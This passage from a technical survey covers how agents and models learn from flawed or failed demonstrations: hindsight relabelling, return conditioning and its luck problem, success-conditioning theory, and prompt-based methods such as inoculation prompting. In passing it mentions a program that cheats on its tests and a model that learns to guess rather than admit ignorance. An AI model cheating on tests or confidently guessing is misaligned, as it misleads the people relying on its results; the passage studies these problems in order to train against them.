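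Ding trained four models and tested them on tasks that weren't in the training data. Training on successes plus relabelled failures beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Ding also reports results for several other ways of using failures with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% | 54.8% |
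| Failures marked as failed | 14.5% | 55.6% |
| Successes only | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| Successes, with matching failures penalised | 21.0% | 64.8% |
| Successes and relabelled failures | 26.5% | 72.6% |

Only part of AgentHER's gain comes from better labels. The method also includes preference training, which teaches the model that a run fits its new request better than its old one. Without this step, the WebArena score was 24.0%. When Ding attached a random request to each failure, the model still scored 20.4%, above the 17.8% from training on successes alone. So about 2.6 of the 8.7 points seem to come from something other than accurate relabelling, such as extra practice at using websites.

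The random requests also raise a question about the two controls that imitate failures. A random request ought to be a worse label than the one the agent was trying to follow, yet it led to a much higher score (20.4% against 13.9%). Ding says the controls used the same 3,000 failures as AgentHER but doesn't mention adding the successes. If the controls left out the successes, or the preference training, the table exaggerates how much worse it is to imitate failures than to relabel them.

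There is better evidence that the skills transfer. Qwen2.5-7B trained only on WebArena runs scored 66.6% on ToolBench when those runs included relabelled failures and 57.1% when they didn't. Relabelling unfinished attempts improved WebArena performance the most, by 11 points, while relabelling attempts in which a tool had crashed added only two. Repeating the process with the trained model's own failures helped less each time, with scores of 26.5%, 27.9% and 28.2% over three rounds.

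### When marking a failure is enough

In Ding's experiments, models trained on failed attempts scored less than one point higher when each attempt carried a note that it had failed. This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Zhang and colleagues, who raised average accuracy from 56% to 68% by changing the instruction to ask for a wrong answer. Other researchers have also trained on marked failures. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists "mistake tuning" (Tong and colleagues, 2024) and a method that adds a prefix to whole runs (Wang and colleagues, 2024).

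The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues trained their model on both right and wrong answers, each with its own instruction. If every example in Ding's control carried the failure note, that model could not have learned how its output should change when the note was left out.

A mark is also less informative for a long run than for a multiple-choice answer. If a web agent takes 20 sensible steps and fails on the 21st, all 21 steps get the same mark.

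The source of the failures may matter as well. *ReflectRL* (2026), which has a model reflect on a failed attempt, reports much larger benefits from failures by expert models than from failures by the trained model or a weaker one. The experts' reasoning stayed valid longer before a specific error. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* similarly cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that models learn much more from near-misses than from random wrong answers. Ding deliberately used a weak model to collect failures, which may have made the marked runs less useful. He didn't vary any of these factors in the marking control, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

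### Taking credit away from failed actions

Training can also keep the good part of a flawed run without relabelling it. In *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025) keep the original goal and remove the credit for individual actions that failed. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" when an agent tries something impossible, such as closing a table. Ordinarily, every action in a successful run gets a credit of 1, including these failed ones. Kruengkrai and Yoshino give them 0 but leave them in the history, so the agent sees the mistake and learns only from what it did next.

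Researchers trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 42 expert demonstrations and then on its own successes over 4,000 attempts. Removing the credit for failed actions raised its success rate from 76% to 82% in familiar rooms and from 68% to 76% in new ones. Deleting those actions altogether gave 79% and 74%, so keeping them in the context helped only a little.

Kruengkrai and Yoshino also made use of failed runs. They took a successful run and a failed run with the same goal, inserted the failed run's extra actions into the successful one, and labelled each inserted action "Nothing happens". Further training on successful runs and these composites raised the scores to 87% and 78%, whereas further training on the unaltered failed runs lowered them to 70% and 61%. Software-repair agents, by contrast, learned nearly as much from failed runs as from successful ones, so how harmful it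 is to imitate failures depends on the task and the agent.

This method needs no relabeller, but it catches only actions that the simulator rejects. A pointless visit to the microwave is a valid action, so it keeps full credit. Li and colleagues' mask can remove such a detour, but it requires an extra model that makes its own mistakes.

A finer method scores each turn by how it changes the prospects of success. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent had to find two activities in online texts and name the one later in the alphabet. Its six turns received credits of +1.47, +0.13, +1.49, 0, −4.83 and −0.78. The agent had almost secured the right answer, but lost it in the fifth turn when a tool call matched its own query. A single "failed" label would treat the useful first and third turns the same as the fifth.

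### Rewriting runs for an agent's memory

Some agents store notes from past attempts and read them before the next one, while the model itself stays unchanged. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) adapts relabelling to such notes in a system called ECHO. In one example, an agent exploring a simulated building failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. ECHO had the model write a short plan for fetching the star.

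This goes further than relabelling, because the agent never picked up the star and the plan describes a success that could have happened. Hu and colleagues tested 40 such plans, and the agent reached the goal with 34 of them. Only two of the six failures came from impossible steps. In the other four, the agent didn't follow the plan.

ECHO raised the average reward in this environment by 80% over an agent without memory. It also beat that baseline in a second test, where agents answered questions by messaging simulated colleagues, but Reflexion, an older method that just has the agent write down what went wrong, was slightly more accurate than ECHO there. A possible reason is that the star's location helps with any later task of finding it, while knowing which colleague answered one question may not help with another.

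Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.6% on WebArena when Ding trained it on runs rewritten by ECHO, compared with 26.5% using AgentHER. Ding suggests that rewriting the steps can amplify errors in reasoning.

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, deal with doubtful labels by running the agent again. A model reads a failed run and writes a task that the agent's behaviour would have solved. The agent then attempts that task from the start, and about half of these attempts succeed. BREW uses the results to write a library of recipes, such as how to export a document. It draws advice about what to avoid from failures and about what to do from successes on the new tasks.

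With relabelling, the success rate on computer-use tasks rose from 56.8% to 61.7% with one model and from 65.8% to 68.3% with another. The gains were 3.4 points on a customer-service benchmark and 1.7 on spreadsheet tasks. Relabelling also increased the number of model calls needed to build the library by about 40%. A second attempt is practical in a simulator or on a spare computer, but a company can't easily ask the same customer to call again with a different problem.

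### Relabelling with rewards

Rare successes are also a problem for robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions. A common training method, GRPO, has the robot attempt one instruction several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the robot learns nothing.

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to write a new instruction that matches what the robot did in one failed attempt. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, the new instruction might be to put the tape in the bowl. The model then scores the whole group of attempts under the new instruction. It can output "Nothing" if the robot touched no object, and "unsure" if it can't determine whether an attempt succeeded.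 Removing either option slowed learning.

On a real robot arm, success at the container task rose from zero to 56% after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, success reached 94%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts and kept everything else the same, success fell to zero. This is much stronger evidence that label accuracy matters than Ding's random-request control, which still beat training on successes alone.

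Xu and colleagues also tried a version of Zhang and colleagues' method, which imitates each relabelled attempt. After 20 training steps it had a success rate of 1.5%, against 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. Li and colleagues got imitation to work in ALFWorld, but they masked irrelevant actions and kept expert demonstrations in the training data throughout. Without these measures, imitating a clumsy robot's relabelled attempts may do harm.

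### From models' failures to people's

Models produced all the runs that these methods relabelled. Kruengkrai and Yoshino explain that even the expert demonstrations in ALFWorld come from a program with hand-written rules. Xu and colleagues first trained their robot on demonstrations in which people steered it, but they relabelled only the robot's own attempts.

AgentHER comes closest to the human case, because its failures are a fixed set from a different agent than the one being trained. Li and colleagues' agent kept producing new runs as it improved, whereas a set of human recordings is fixed. They also tested BAGEL, which uses the same large relabeller but fixes its data in advance. With BAGEL, the agent completed 88% of tasks in familiar rooms and 87% in new ones, compared with 94% and 96% with their own method. BAGEL also gives each run only one goal, so the difference can't be attributed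 to fresh data alone.

The relabellers also had unusually clear evidence, such as ALFWorld's written result for every action. A video of a person in a kitchen has no such descriptions, and there is no simulator to show whether the advice in an essay or a forum post worked.

People also fail in different ways from agents. A relabeller that can detect an agent's third visit to the same cupboard may not be able to handle a beginner who nudges a drawer for half a minute before it closes, since every nudge is relevant to the goal. A person acting on a false belief may achieve nothing that another person would ask for. A direct test would give beginners the same household or web tasks, relabel their attempts, and compare the results with those from discarding the failures.

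## Why actions that reached a goal can still be bad examples

Hindsight relabelling treats whatever an agent did before reaching a goal as a good way of reaching it. This can be wrong because the agent was lucky or because it chose its actions for a different goal. Researchers have studied both problems in games and robotics, often with a score as the goal.

### Asking for a high score

An agent's *return* is the total reward it collects in one attempt. In *return conditioning*, a developer labels each recorded attempt with its return, trains a model to imitate the actions that go with each label, and then asks the model for a high return. This is hindsight relabelling in which the achieved goal is a score.

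Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built the best-known version, which uses the same type of network as a language model. Before each action, the network receives the *return-to-go*, the reward still to come in that attempt:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

where rₜ is the reward at step t and T is the last step. During training, this number comes from the recording. Afterwards, the developer chooses the first value, such as 1 for success, and a program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it.

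An example from Chen and colleagues shows why this approach is attractive for flawed demonstrations. They trained a model only on random walks around a network of points, with a penalty of 1 for every step spent away from the destination. Most of the walks wandered, but from each point some happened to take a short route to the destination. When the model was set to aim for the highest possible return from each point, it took the shortest paths.

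In nine tests with simulated walking and hopping robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Imitating every attempt, without labels, averaged 46.4, and CQL, a reinforcement-learning method for recorded data, averaged 63.9.

Discarding the bad attempts may work as well as labelling them. Chen and colleagues found that imitating only the highest-scoring part of the data could match or beat other methods when data were plentiful. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) found that this kind of filtering matched or beat Decision Transformer on robot tasks with sparse rewards (*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*). Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) expect labelling to work better than filtering only if the low-scoring attempts contain useful information about how to act (*When does return-conditioned supervised learning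 work for offline reinforcement learning?*).

### A gamble that sometimes pays

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a simple game in which return conditioning fails. A player chooses once between two gambles and a safe option, and the recorded players chose each option a third of the time.

| Choice | Average earnings | Chance of earning exactly 1 | Share of the attempts that earned 1 |
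|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | −5 | 0% | 0 |
| Second gamble | −2.5 | 50% | 1/3 |
| Safe option | 1 | 100% | 2/3 |

A developer who wants the model to earn 1 asks for a return of 1. The model then does what players did when they earned 1, so it takes the second gamble a third of the time. Its average earnings are

(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17

although the safe option earns 1 every time.

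More data would not help. A third of the attempts that earned 1 came from the second gamble, and a larger sample would only measure that third more precisely. The model needs information from the attempts where the second gamble lost, but those have a different label, so the gamble never loses among the attempts labelled 1. Paster and colleagues tested return conditioning on the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, and it did no better when they increased the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps.

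The same thing can happen when the goal is an event instead of a score. Suppose people have to make a die show a particular number. 90% of them roll it, and the rest place it with the right face up. Someone who needed a six rolls a four, and a relabeller changes the goal to "show a four". The label is true, but rolling is a poor way to get a four. If people need each number equally often, 90% of the fours come from rolls. A model trained on the relabelled data would roll 90% of the time when asked for a four and succeed 25% of the time, as often as the people did.

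### Which goals a model can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for an imitator to reach a goal every time. For each step, it must be true that

P(next state | history, goal reached in the end) = P(next state | history)

where the history includes the action just taken. In other words, learning that an attempt eventually reached the goal must tell us nothing extra about how the world responded to the agent's actions. The second gamble breaks this rule. It normally wins half the time, but if we learn that the attempt earned 1, we know that it won.

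The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that fits them perfectly, and a policy that takes the whole history into account. An earlier draft considered only the latest state and action, until the *Dichotomy of Control* team, working on a related paper, found a counterexample.

The remedy, called ESPER, replaces each attempt's own return with the average return of similar attempts.

1. One network sorts the attempts into groups. It learns to choose groups that help predict the agent's actions but don't help a second network predict how the environment responds.
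2. Another network estimates the average return in each group.
3. The policy trains on the recorded actions, with the group's average as the label.

In the game above, ESPER can group together all the attempts that took the second gamble. The winners and losers then both get the label −2.5, and only the safe option gets the label 1.

Paster and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks where the best possible average score is 1.

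| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a player who drops every piece there, which can win quickly but is unreliable. The score for return conditioning on this task is uncertain. Paster and colleagues write that it never averaged more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER did better whichever figure is used.

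ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER gives two very different kinds of behaviour the same label if they have the same average return, so the policy may blend them. Their method labels each attempt with a learned code that describes the agent's behaviour but contains no information about chance events. A second network estimates the return for each code, and the developer uses the code with the highest estimate.

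In a starker example, also from Yang and colleagues, one action has a 1% chance of earning 100 and the other always earns 10. Only the first action can earn 100, so a model given the highest return in the data as its target always takes that action, and earns 1 on average.

### How much randomness the method tolerates

Most standard tests for these methods involve little or no randomness, which helps explain why Decision Transformer did well on them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning comes close to its target under three conditions.

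- The recorded agents earn the target return at least a fraction α of the time.
- Each action has its usual result except with probability ε or less.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

If an attempt lasts H steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a ten-step task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise at each step, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the recorded attempts reached the target. If only a hundredth did, the limit rises to 10.2, which is no guarantee because the shortfall can't exceed 10. A small amount of randomness matters more when the target is rarely reached, because a larger share of the attempts that reached it may have been lucky.

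With no randomness, the shortfall is zero. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee for relabelled goals also assumes a perfectly predictable world. Their policy is given the number of steps remaining, and an action that once led to the museum in ten steps leaves the walker within nine steps of it. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) extends such results by proving that, under certain conditions, behaviour stays close to the best possible if the randomness is small enough. For some less predictable worlds, though, a tiny change in the odds can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goals.

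Even when luck plays no part, return conditioning can't combine the best parts of different attempts, a process researchers call *stitching*. Suppose one visitor walks from the hotel to the market in 10 minutes and then takes 30 to reach the station, while another takes 40 minutes to the market and 10 to the station. The fastest recorded trip took 40 minutes, so that is the best a developer can ask for, even though combining the two faster halves would take only 20.

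Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, fix this by resetting the target at every step to the best return that any recorded attempt earned from the current state. The model would set off like the first visitor and continue from the market like the second. The fix works best in predictable environments, because when outcomes depend heavily on chance, as in a casino, the best recorded return was probably lucky.

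Even in a predictable world, good attempts may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which a model needs about 10^(H/2) attempts at a task of H steps before it prefers the right first action, which is about ten billion attempts for a 20-step task.

### Attempts made for other reasons

Relabelling also pools attempts that had different purposes. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues) shows that a policy trained on this pool can be far from optimal.

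Let β(a | s, e) be the probability that an agent with intended goal e takes action a in situation s. Relabelling replaces e with an achieved goal, so a model can no longer tell which attempts were made for which purpose. In situation s, the pooled attempts follow the average

β(a | s) = Σₑ p(e | s) β(a | s, e)

where p(e | s) is the share of visits to s by agents with goal e. The model then learns how likely each action was in the attempts that later reached some goal g. By Bayes' rule, that is

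π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where P(g | s, a) is the chance of later reaching g after taking action a. Training therefore has the same effect as two separate steps. The first averages the policies for all goals, and the second gives more weight to actions that more often led to g. The second step always helps, but it may not make up for the damage done by the first.

Suppose a red bus goes to the museum on 60% of its trips and to the station on the other 40%, while a green bus does the reverse. Equal numbers of people want each destination, and 90% of each group choose the bus that is more likely to go there. People who want the museum therefore get there 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

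A relabeller now labels every trip with the place it reached. Half of the passengers took each bus, so 60% of the trips that ended at the museum were on the red bus. A model trained on those trips takes the red bus only 60% of the time and reaches the museum on 52% of its trips. Although every label is correct, the model reaches the museum less often than the people who were trying to get there.

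In Eysenbach and colleagues' example with two equally common goals and a single decision, relabelling makes the policies about 13% worse. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a bigger network wouldn't help. They also show that repeating relabelling can make a policy worse each time. In a simple navigation task, they asked for one destination nine times as often as the other. The agent learned a nearly ideal route to the common destination but not to the rare one, because most of the pooled actions led elsewhere.

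Averaging does no harm if attempts at different goals never pass through the same situations. It can even help if different goals call for similar actions, since the model then gets more examples of the right action. Averaging is also harmless if a developer cares about only one goal and asks for only that goal when collecting attempts. Zhang and colleagues did this with language models by asking for a correct answer every time and relabelling the wrong answers afterwards.

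To correct the averaging, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second model on the same actions without any goals. This model learns the pooled average β(a | s). They then adjust the original policy for each goal in proportion to

β(a | s, g) × π(a | s, g) / β(a | s)

The ratio measures how much an action changes the chance of reaching g. In the bus example, when the goal is the museum, the ratio is 1.2 for the red bus and 0.8 for the green one. Weighting the museum-goers' own choices by this ratio raises their use of the red bus from 90% to 93%, and their success rate from 58% to 58.6%.

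The correction improved the median result by only 3% on five simulated tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used. The improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the mix of actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. They suspect the original tasks happened to be easy because the data were spread so evenly. Human demonstrations are rarely so balanced, since people do some tasks far more often than others.

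Their proof that the corrected method works also requires discarding any attempt that an agent pursuing the new goal would have been much more or much less likely to make. They found this step unnecessary in practice. But the correction does require a policy for each intended goal, so a developer needs to know what the demonstrators were trying to do. Recordings of people at play often lack this information.

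### Why imitating successes can't lower the success rate

These failures seem to conflict with *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which proves that imitating only successful attempts can't lower the success rate. But the proof assumes the model learns exactly how the original policy acted when it succeeded.

The argument is short for a task with a single decision. Suppose the original policy takes action a with probability p(a), and the action succeeds with probability q(a). The overall success rate is V = Σ p(a) q(a). Among the successes, action a has a share of p(a) q(a) / V, so the new policy takes it with that probability. The new success rate is

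Σ p(a) q(a)² / V

The new rate is the average of q² divided by the average of q. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the new rate is at least V. Russo proves the same for tasks with many steps, from every state along the way.

But the improvement can be tiny. Russo gives the example of two slot-machine arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A player who pulls each arm equally often wins 50% of the time. Of those wins, 49.5% come from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so a model that imitates the wins pulls the second arm 50.5% of the time. Its success rate is

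0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505. The model gains 0.00005 out of a possible 0.005, or 1%.

The size of the gain depends on how much the choice of action affects success. Russo calls this *action-influence* and defines it as

(standard deviation of q / average of q)²

For the two arms, the action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)², or 0.0001. For a single decision, it equals the relative improvement, so the success rate here rises by 0.01% of its starting value. With several steps, the improvement from any state is at least as large as the action-influence in that state.

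Action-influence also equals the *chi-squared divergence* between the new and old policies, a measure of how much their probabilities differ:

Σ p(a) × (new probability / p(a) − 1)²

Russo shows that, to a first approximation, success conditioning makes the largest improvement possible within a certain limit on average divergence from the original policy. This makes it a cautious method, because the measure of divergence heavily penalises making rare actions common. The result also means developers don't need new attempts to check whether training achieved much. They can calculate how far the policy moved using the models from before and after training and the successful attempts they already have.

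The formula for the new policy also limits how much the policy can change. It multiplies each action's probability by q(a) / V, which can't exceed 1 / V. If the old policy succeeds half the time, no action can become more than twice as likely. An action that no demonstrator took keeps a probability of zero, even if it would have worked well.

A developer who finds this too cautious can strengthen the effect. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) train one network with and without the success label, then amplify the difference between its two outputs. In the ideal case, this is like multiplying p(a) by a power of q(a) instead of q(a) itself. With a power of 100, the slot-machine player would choose the better arm 88% of the time and achieve about three quarters of the possible gain.

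In tests by Frans and colleagues, their method reliably improved policies that imitate relabelled attempts at reaching goals, and sometimes doubled the success rate. They can adjust its strength after training, but setting it too high eventually makes the policy worse. A high power also exaggerates errors, so a model that had wrongly judged the first arm slightly better would mostly choose it.

### How these results fit together

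The proofs agree once we account for what each one measures and what it compares the new policy with. The table applies the proofs to the examples above. For the example where one action has a 1% chance of earning 100, we assume that demonstrators take each action half the time.

| Example | Before | After imitating successes | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game: chance of earning 1 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
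| Gambling game: average earnings | −2.17 | −0.17 | 1 |
| 1% chance of 100, or a sure 10: chance of earning 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% chance of 100, or a sure 10: average earnings | 5.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Two slot-machine arms: chance of winning | 50% | 50.005% | 50.5% |
| Buses: chance of reaching the museum, for all passengers | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Buses: the same, for passengers who wanted the museum | 58% | 52% | 60% |

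In the gambling game, imitation raises the chance of earning 1 from 50% to 83%, as Russo's theorem predicts, because the model drops the gamble that never earns 1 and takes the safe option more often. Average earnings also rise, but they remain far below the 1 that the safe option guarantees. "Earned 1" is a poor criterion for success if the developer cares about average earnings, because it ignores how much the remaining gamble loses when it fails.

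Imitating the attempts that earned 100 doubles the chance of earning 100, but it cuts average earnings from 5.5 to 1 because it means always choosing the bet with the lower average payoff.

Russo proposes avoiding this by rescaling returns to between 0 and 1 and counting each attempt as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. An attempt that earned 100 always counts, and one that earned 10 counts a tenth of the time. The sure action therefore succeeds 10% of the time and the risky one 1% of the time. A model trained on these successes takes the sure action 91% of the time and earns 9.2 on average, up from 5.5.

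A stricter criterion can be better, up to a point. Russo considers 100 slot-machine arms, of which 99 average 0.5 but often give very high or very low results, and one reliably pays around 0.9. Counting only fairly high results as successes favours the reliable arm more strongly than the rescaled criterion does. But if the threshold is too high, the erratic arms exceed it more often than the reliable one, and performance falls below that of the original policy.

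The bus example shows why Russo's guarantee and the result from Eysenbach and colleagues only appear to conflict. Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with the one that produced the data, which after relabelling is the pooled behaviour of all the passengers. The model improves on that pooled behaviour, from 50% to 52%. Eysenbach and colleagues prove this improvement too, but they also compare the model with the passengers who wanted to go to the museum, who did better than the model, at 58%.

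An improvement can also look like a failure when compared with the best possible policy. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, demonstrators take a good action 1% of the time, which succeeds 99% of the time, and otherwise take a bad action, which succeeds 1% of the time. Each action produces half of the successes, so a model that imitates only the successful attempts chooses each action half the time and succeeds half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues present this as a failure because always taking the good action would succeed 99% of the time. But it is also a 25-fold improvement on the demonstrators, who succeeded only about 2% of the time.

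Repeating the process would help both in this example and in the gambling game. If the developer lets the new policy play the gambling game and trains it to imitate the attempts that earned 1, the share of gambles falls from a third to a fifth. Another round lowers it to a ninth. Each round requires new attempts, which a fixed set of human recordings can't provide.

### Text, websites and people

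When a language model writes a response by itself, its environment is deterministic, because each new token is added to the end of the text. The luck problem in its original form, where a chance event in the environment makes a bad action succeed, therefore doesn't arise.

Russo shows that this also makes the training loss more informative. If a model's loss on successful responses exceeds the ideal by Δ, its success rate differs from that of exact success conditioning by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 for a whole response therefore changes the success rate by at most ten percentage points. In an unpredictable environment the limit is looser, because successful attempts may have passed through situations that the model will rarely encounter.

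But a poor criterion can reward guessing. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to a certain kind of question. Sometimes it admits this, and sometimes it guesses, with a 30% chance of being right. If a developer keeps only the right answers as training examples, every example kept will be a guess. These guesses weren't right by luck in the sense that a bet is, since the same answer to the same question would be right again. But the model also learns to guess on new questions, where it will usually be wrong. As in the gambling game, the examples were chosen for their wins, without accounting for the harm done by losses.

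Averaging is probably a minor problem for single responses. It can occur if a developer relabels responses to different requests about the same document, because the responses share a starting point. But they soon diverge, leaving little to average. Over-caution is more likely to matter, for instance if all of a model's usual approaches to a problem work about equally often.

Agents that use websites or talk to people face all of these problems. Paster and colleagues list conversation and driving among the tasks that involve chance, either because the world is random or because the agent can't see all of it. A customer-service agent might cancel one of a customer's two orders without asking which one she meant, and happen to choose the right one. A filter or relabeller that looks only at the outcome wouldn't detect the mistake. The action masking that Li and colleagues use wouldn't help either,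 because cancelling the order is clearly relevant to the goal.

Averaging can also affect web agents. Attempts at many tasks start from the same home page, and after relabelling they all become examples of what to click there. If most users of a shop's website want to track a parcel, an agent trained on their relabelled visits may head for the tracking page even when asked to return a pair of shoes. This is more likely if some of those users later reached the returns page by accident.

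A developer can check whether a success was luck by having the agent try the task again, much as Kirtania and colleagues did with their relabelled tasks. ESPER is an alternative when a second attempt is impossible, but Paster and colleagues tested it on small games and simulated robots. Predicting how a customer will respond would be much harder than predicting where the next tile will appear in 2048.

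Recordings of people present the same difficulty. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and reaches the station, the recording shows a fast way to get there but not how often overtaking there ends in a crash. A developer can't ask him to repeat it a hundred times to find out, so they would need many recordings of different drivers at similar bends, including some that ended in a crash.

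## Changing the context of a flawed example

A burglar who opens a door in ten seconds has already achieved his goal, so a relabeller has no better goal to assign to the demonstration. *Context swapping* can still be used, because it puts his actions in a context that names the flaw or asks for it. For example, a developer might put "Behave like a burglar" before the demonstration during training and leave that instruction out afterwards.

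In hindsight relabelling, the developer wants the model to get better at the new request, such as putting a mug on a fridge. A developer who swaps the context instead hopes the model will show the flaw only in response to a request that nobody is going to make. The model may still pick locks if someone tells it to behave like a burglar, but it can also learn from the rest of the example. An insulting forum reply may contain a persuasive argument, and a program that cheats on its tests may be tidy Python.

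### Labels for good and bad answers

The simplest new context is a quality label, like the "good" and "bad" markers that Korbak and colleagues added to pretraining text. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) trains a model on examples that each contain a question, followed by "Bad:" and an answer that people disliked, then "Good:" and one they preferred. The labels don't count towards the loss. Once the model is in use, the developer adds "Good:" to the user's question.

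Chain of Hindsight labels a bad answer as bad, rather than looking for a goal that the answer achieved, as its name might suggest. The model can then learn how bad and good answers to the same question differ. The two answers are often so similar that a model could get a low loss by copying most of the first into the second. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid up to 5% of the earlier words at random.

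They trained early open models, GPT-J and OPT, and hired 75 people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows the average of their ratings for accuracy, coherence and coverage.

| Compared with | Chain of Hindsight better | Other method better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
| Imitating good answers only | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| One labelled answer per example | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
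| Imitating good answers and penalising bad ones | 61.7% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from human ratings | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |

Penalising bad answers did worst, losing by a wider margin than no fine-tuning. Training on one labelled answer at a time, which is closest to Korbak and colleagues' markers, lost by 13 points, and imitating only the good answers lost by 16. So the model seems to have learned a little from the bad answers when they were simply labelled, and more when it was shown both answers together.

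Some newer methods use an invented word as the label. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks unsafe text with a "quarantine" token during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. However, related English words in a prompt can bring back the unsafe behaviour.

### Comments on single actions

A single label for a whole attempt is crude if only one of the agent's many actions was a mistake. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) instead attaches comments to individual actions. The agent moves around a small grid, picking up coloured objects and putting them next to others. To make flawed demonstrations, a program replaced some of a perfect planner's moves with random ones and let the planner recover. Another program commented when the agent completed part of the task, disturbed the wrong object, or tried something impossible, such as walking through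 a closed door. The agent then predicted its next action from input that included these comments.

Agents trained on about 4,000 perfect and 8,000 flawed demonstrations with comments handled new combinations of instructions better than agents trained on about 12,000 perfect ones. Numerical rewards worked about as well as comments when the agent received them equally often. The benefit probably came from marking the mistakes, whether in words or numbers.

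The flaws in this experiment were random moves, which Sojib and Begum found imitate beginners' errors poorly. The commenting program could also read the exact state of the game. Commenting accurately on a video of someone struggling with a drawer would be much harder.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use comments to judge the agent during training instead of giving them to it as input. A program writes a comment on every recorded action, covering how far the task has got, whether the action was good, and how the agent should move. A language model learns to predict these comments from both expert and flawed demonstrations. The agent then imitates only the experts, but it receives an extra penalty

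max(0, loss of the expert's comment given the agent's action − loss of the expert's comment given the expert's action)

If the expert's comment is "moving towards the block" and the agent moves away from it, that comment becomes improbable and the penalty rises. The judge learns to recognise bad actions from the flawed demonstrations, but the agent never copies them. Yang and colleagues report that the method consistently beat earlier ones on eight simulated driving, navigation and manipulation tasks. The method needs some expert demonstrations, which a developer with only beginners' recordings wouldn't have.

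### Asking for the flaw during training

On the same day in October 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues released separate papers called *Inoculation Prompting*. In this method, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training.

Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment uses answers with two habits, one wanted and one unwanted.

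1. They took short maths questions in English and rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters.
2. They put "You always speak in Spanish." before every question.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the questions and answers in the usual way.
4. They removed the instruction and gave the model ordinary requests on other subjects.

The model answered in English and often in capitals. Without the instruction in step 2, it learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When "You always capitalize your responses." replaced that instruction, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where asking for Spanish also weakened the capitals somewhat, but this didn't happen in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

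The method also worked when the two habits came from different examples. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, the fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

### Why the request weakens the lesson

Both groups explain the effect by how much the model still has to learn from the example. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering an English question in Spanish. The choice of language in a Spanish answer then adds 6.9 to the loss, and training reduces this by making Spanish more likely. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, the chance might be 95% and the loss only 0.05, so training hardly needs to change the model's choice of language. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

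*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much of the lesson a prompt accounts for as

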